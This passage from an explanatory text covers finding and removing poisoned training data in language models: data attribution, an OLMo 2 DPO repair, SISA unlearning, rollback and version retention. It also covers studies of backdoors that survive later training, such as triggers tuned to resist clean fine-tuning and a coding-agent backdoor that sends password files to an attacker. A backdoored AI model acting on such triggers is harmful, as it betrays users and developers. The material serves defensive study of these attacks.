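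Different attribution methods may blame different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer should therefore confirm a result by retraining before accusing an annotator.

### A repair of OLMo 2

Researchers usually test tracing methods on examples they planted themselves, because nobody knows the true causes of a fault in real data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced and largely repaired a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints.

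The developers had trained OLMo 2 with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Twenty language models supplied the answers, and GPT-4o scored them. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. The trained model still refused most harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Standard safety tests miss this because their prompts don't include such instructions.

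Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault through the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the worse answer from those for the better one, which gives a direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar direction for the fault from 150 prompts that produced it, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched it. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model that judged each pair.

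They then changed the data, repeated the DPO training from the earlier checkpoint, and tested each new model on 120 harmful requests with added instructions.

| OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights | Harmful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before DPO | almost none | 53.8% |
| Original DPO training | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| 30,000 highest-ranked pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9% |
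| Labels swapped on the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 68.2% |
| All pairs from four of the source models removed | 1.17% | 74.2% |

Going back to the earlier checkpoint would almost eliminate the fault, but it would lower the mathematics score by nearly 19 points. Retraining on cleaned data removed most of the fault and preserved the mathematics score. The best result came from excluding answers from the four source models that a variant of the ranking linked most strongly to the fault, which is possible only if the developer has recorded which model wrote each answer.

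The figure for swapped labels looks better than it should, because swapping 30,000 labels at random also lowered the harmful rate, to 4.96%. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, depending on the run, so a search by halves could easily pick the wrong half if one batch of feedback changed the rate by only half a percentage point. The study covers only one fault because every test required a full round of DPO training, and only one family of models because Xiao and Aranguri knew of no other recent, competitive open model with the necessary data and checkpoints.

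### Retraining only the affected part

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to remove data with less computation when people ask a company to delete their information. The method, SISA, divides the training data into separate shards and trains a small model on each. The models vote on every answer. SISA also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the checkpoint before its slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

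With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA sped up the deletion of eight examples from a set of shopping records by a factor of 4.63, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it sped up the deletion of 39 examples by a factor of only 1.36, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

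Bourtoule and colleagues focused on privacy rather than poisoning because privacy requires a stricter guarantee. Their method would save little retraining if an attacker's 100 votes were spread randomly across 20 shards, because almost every shard would contain at least one. Putting all of an account's votes in the same shard would confine an attacker with one account to one shard, but an attacker with 20 accounts would still reach about 13.

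Voting suits a model that chooses between a few labels. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace voting for most of the tasks it studied, and 20 chatbots would rarely write the same answer. Saved checkpoints are more useful for language models. If a developer trains on 64 batches in order and batch 40 is bad, the developer can go back to the checkpoint before batch 40 and repeat only batches 41 to 64. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, this works only if that checkpoint was saved.

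Other methods try to remove the influence of bad examples by adjusting the trained model's weights. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on image classifiers and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even though the tests assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how attackers can submit data designed to make deletion slow and then request its deletion.

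### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes the version in service but not the feedback store. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch restores a backdoor if some of the poisoned data remain undiscovered. In the coin-flip experiments, 100 poisoned votes had a measurable effect, so if a developer found and deleted 90 out of 200, the remaining 110 might bring the fault back.

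A rollback also does not repair a successor that has already inherited the fault, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins. The developer has to search the release records for every version that used the same feedback or learned from the faulty version's answers.

Users also lose whatever the newer version did better, including any security fixes. If the newer version had learned to resist a known jailbreak, the restored one will be vulnerable to it again. When a fix is in the surrounding code, the developer can keep the new code and restore only the weights. But the developer may never have run that combination before, so it needs testing like any other new version.

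#### How long to keep old versions

A developer can roll back only if it still has a version from before the poisoning. Suppose a developer releases a version every 30 days and deletes each one 90 days after it leaves service.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1, which is clean, enters service |
| 30 | Version 2, the first trained on the false votes, replaces it |
| 60 | Version 3 replaces version 2 |
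| 120 | The developer deletes version 1 |
| 150 | The developer deletes version 2 |
| 155 | A user reports the fault |

By day 155 every stored version contains the poison. The developer noticed the fault 125 days after it entered service, so a retention period of 90 days was too short, while 180 days would have preserved version 1. The retention period, counted from the day a version leaves service, has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a fault. The developer has to keep the feedback batches and release records for at least as long, or it will have a clean version but no way to find the source of the poison.

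How long to keep old versions should depend on the longest time it takes to detect a problem, not the average. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but four months passed between the release of GPT-5.1 and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. Gradual poisoning is a reason to keep versions even longer, because it leaves no obvious last good version.

A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year. Keeping one a day for the past month and one a week for the rest of the year would reduce that to about 78. In the worst case, the developer would have to go back a week further than necessary.

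### Whether further training removes a backdoor

If ordinary training on clean data erased whatever an attacker had planted, a developer could simply carry on from the faulty version. Whether it does depends partly on how the clean training and the backdoor interact. Let g_c be the slope of the loss on clean data, and g_b the slope of a loss that is low when the backdoor works well. A step of clean training changes the weights by −η g_c, where η is the learning rate, so it changes the backdoor's loss by about

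−η (g_b · g_c)

If the product in brackets is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, clean training makes the backdoor stronger.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this by choosing the trigger's wording so that the two slopes point in similar directions. After further training on clean film reviews, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while that of a backdoor optimised in this way stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of training on different tasks, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect and optimised ones lost less than 1%.

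*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents built on a poisoned model. A trigger comment in a program makes the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. A developer unaware of the backdoor trains the model on clean coding examples, then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

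| Weights | Ordinary backdoor, after clean examples | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Imitating clean examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, which had worked every time before the clean training. Reinforcement learning then removed almost nothing more. This fits an earlier result that Zhan and colleagues cite. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors for writing insecure code survived safety training by reinforcement learning. Each figure in the table comes from 100 attempts, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful.

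The attack would have been easy to notice in the largest model. The original solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, and the poisoned version solved 6.7%. A developer that compared the two would have had good reason to reject the poisoned version.

Backdoors planted during pretraining can be harder to notice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, 0.1% of which described a false rule about downloading and running a certain script when a file path contains the word "anthropic". They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. In the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of test prompts after imitation training. The figure was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. General ability was the same as in a clean model.

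Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of about 8% per try could produce the same result. But an attacker may need only one success. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path, the final figure was 10.5%.

Whether poisoning survives later training depends on the attacker's aim too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, describes an experiment that also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Attacks that made the model produce useless text, changed its beliefs or revealed its prompt survived later training, but an attack that made it give harmful answers persisted less strongly.

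In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, and one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't calculate in advance how much clean training is enough to remove a backdoor.

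The developer also cannot easily check afterwards whether a backdoor remains, because the researchers could measure this only by using triggers they had chosen themselves. Even a developer that knew the trigger could be misled by a small test. If a backdoor still works 7% of the time, a test of 20 attempts has a 23% chance of missing it.

None of these experiments tested a falsehood planted through votes. Later training would probably weaken one considerably, because someone with an ordinary account can't tune a backdoor to survive the way Cui and Zhan's attackers did. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the falsehood would disappear.

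### Patching forward or going back

Patching forward means leaving the faulty version in service and correcting it with a new instruction, a change to the code or more training. This keeps the version's new skills and security fixes, and it can be very fast, as with OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt. It works best when the developer understands the fault and can tell whether it is gone. For example, removing the faulty line from Claude Code's prompt made more sense than withdrawing Opus 4.7.

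A developer can roll back a system without understanding the fault. If the restored version predates the bad data, any backdoor the data introduced is gone, even if nobody learns its trigger. The developer also knows how that version behaves with real users. These are strong reasons to roll back first when a fault is dangerous or its cause is unknown, unless the old version has a security hole that is worse than the fault.

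The restored version can then stay in service while the developer cleans the data and retrains, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. Patching the faulty weights instead would avoid that retraining. This was reasonable for the goblins because anyone could see whether the instruction worked, but nobody can write a similar instruction against a trigger they don't know.
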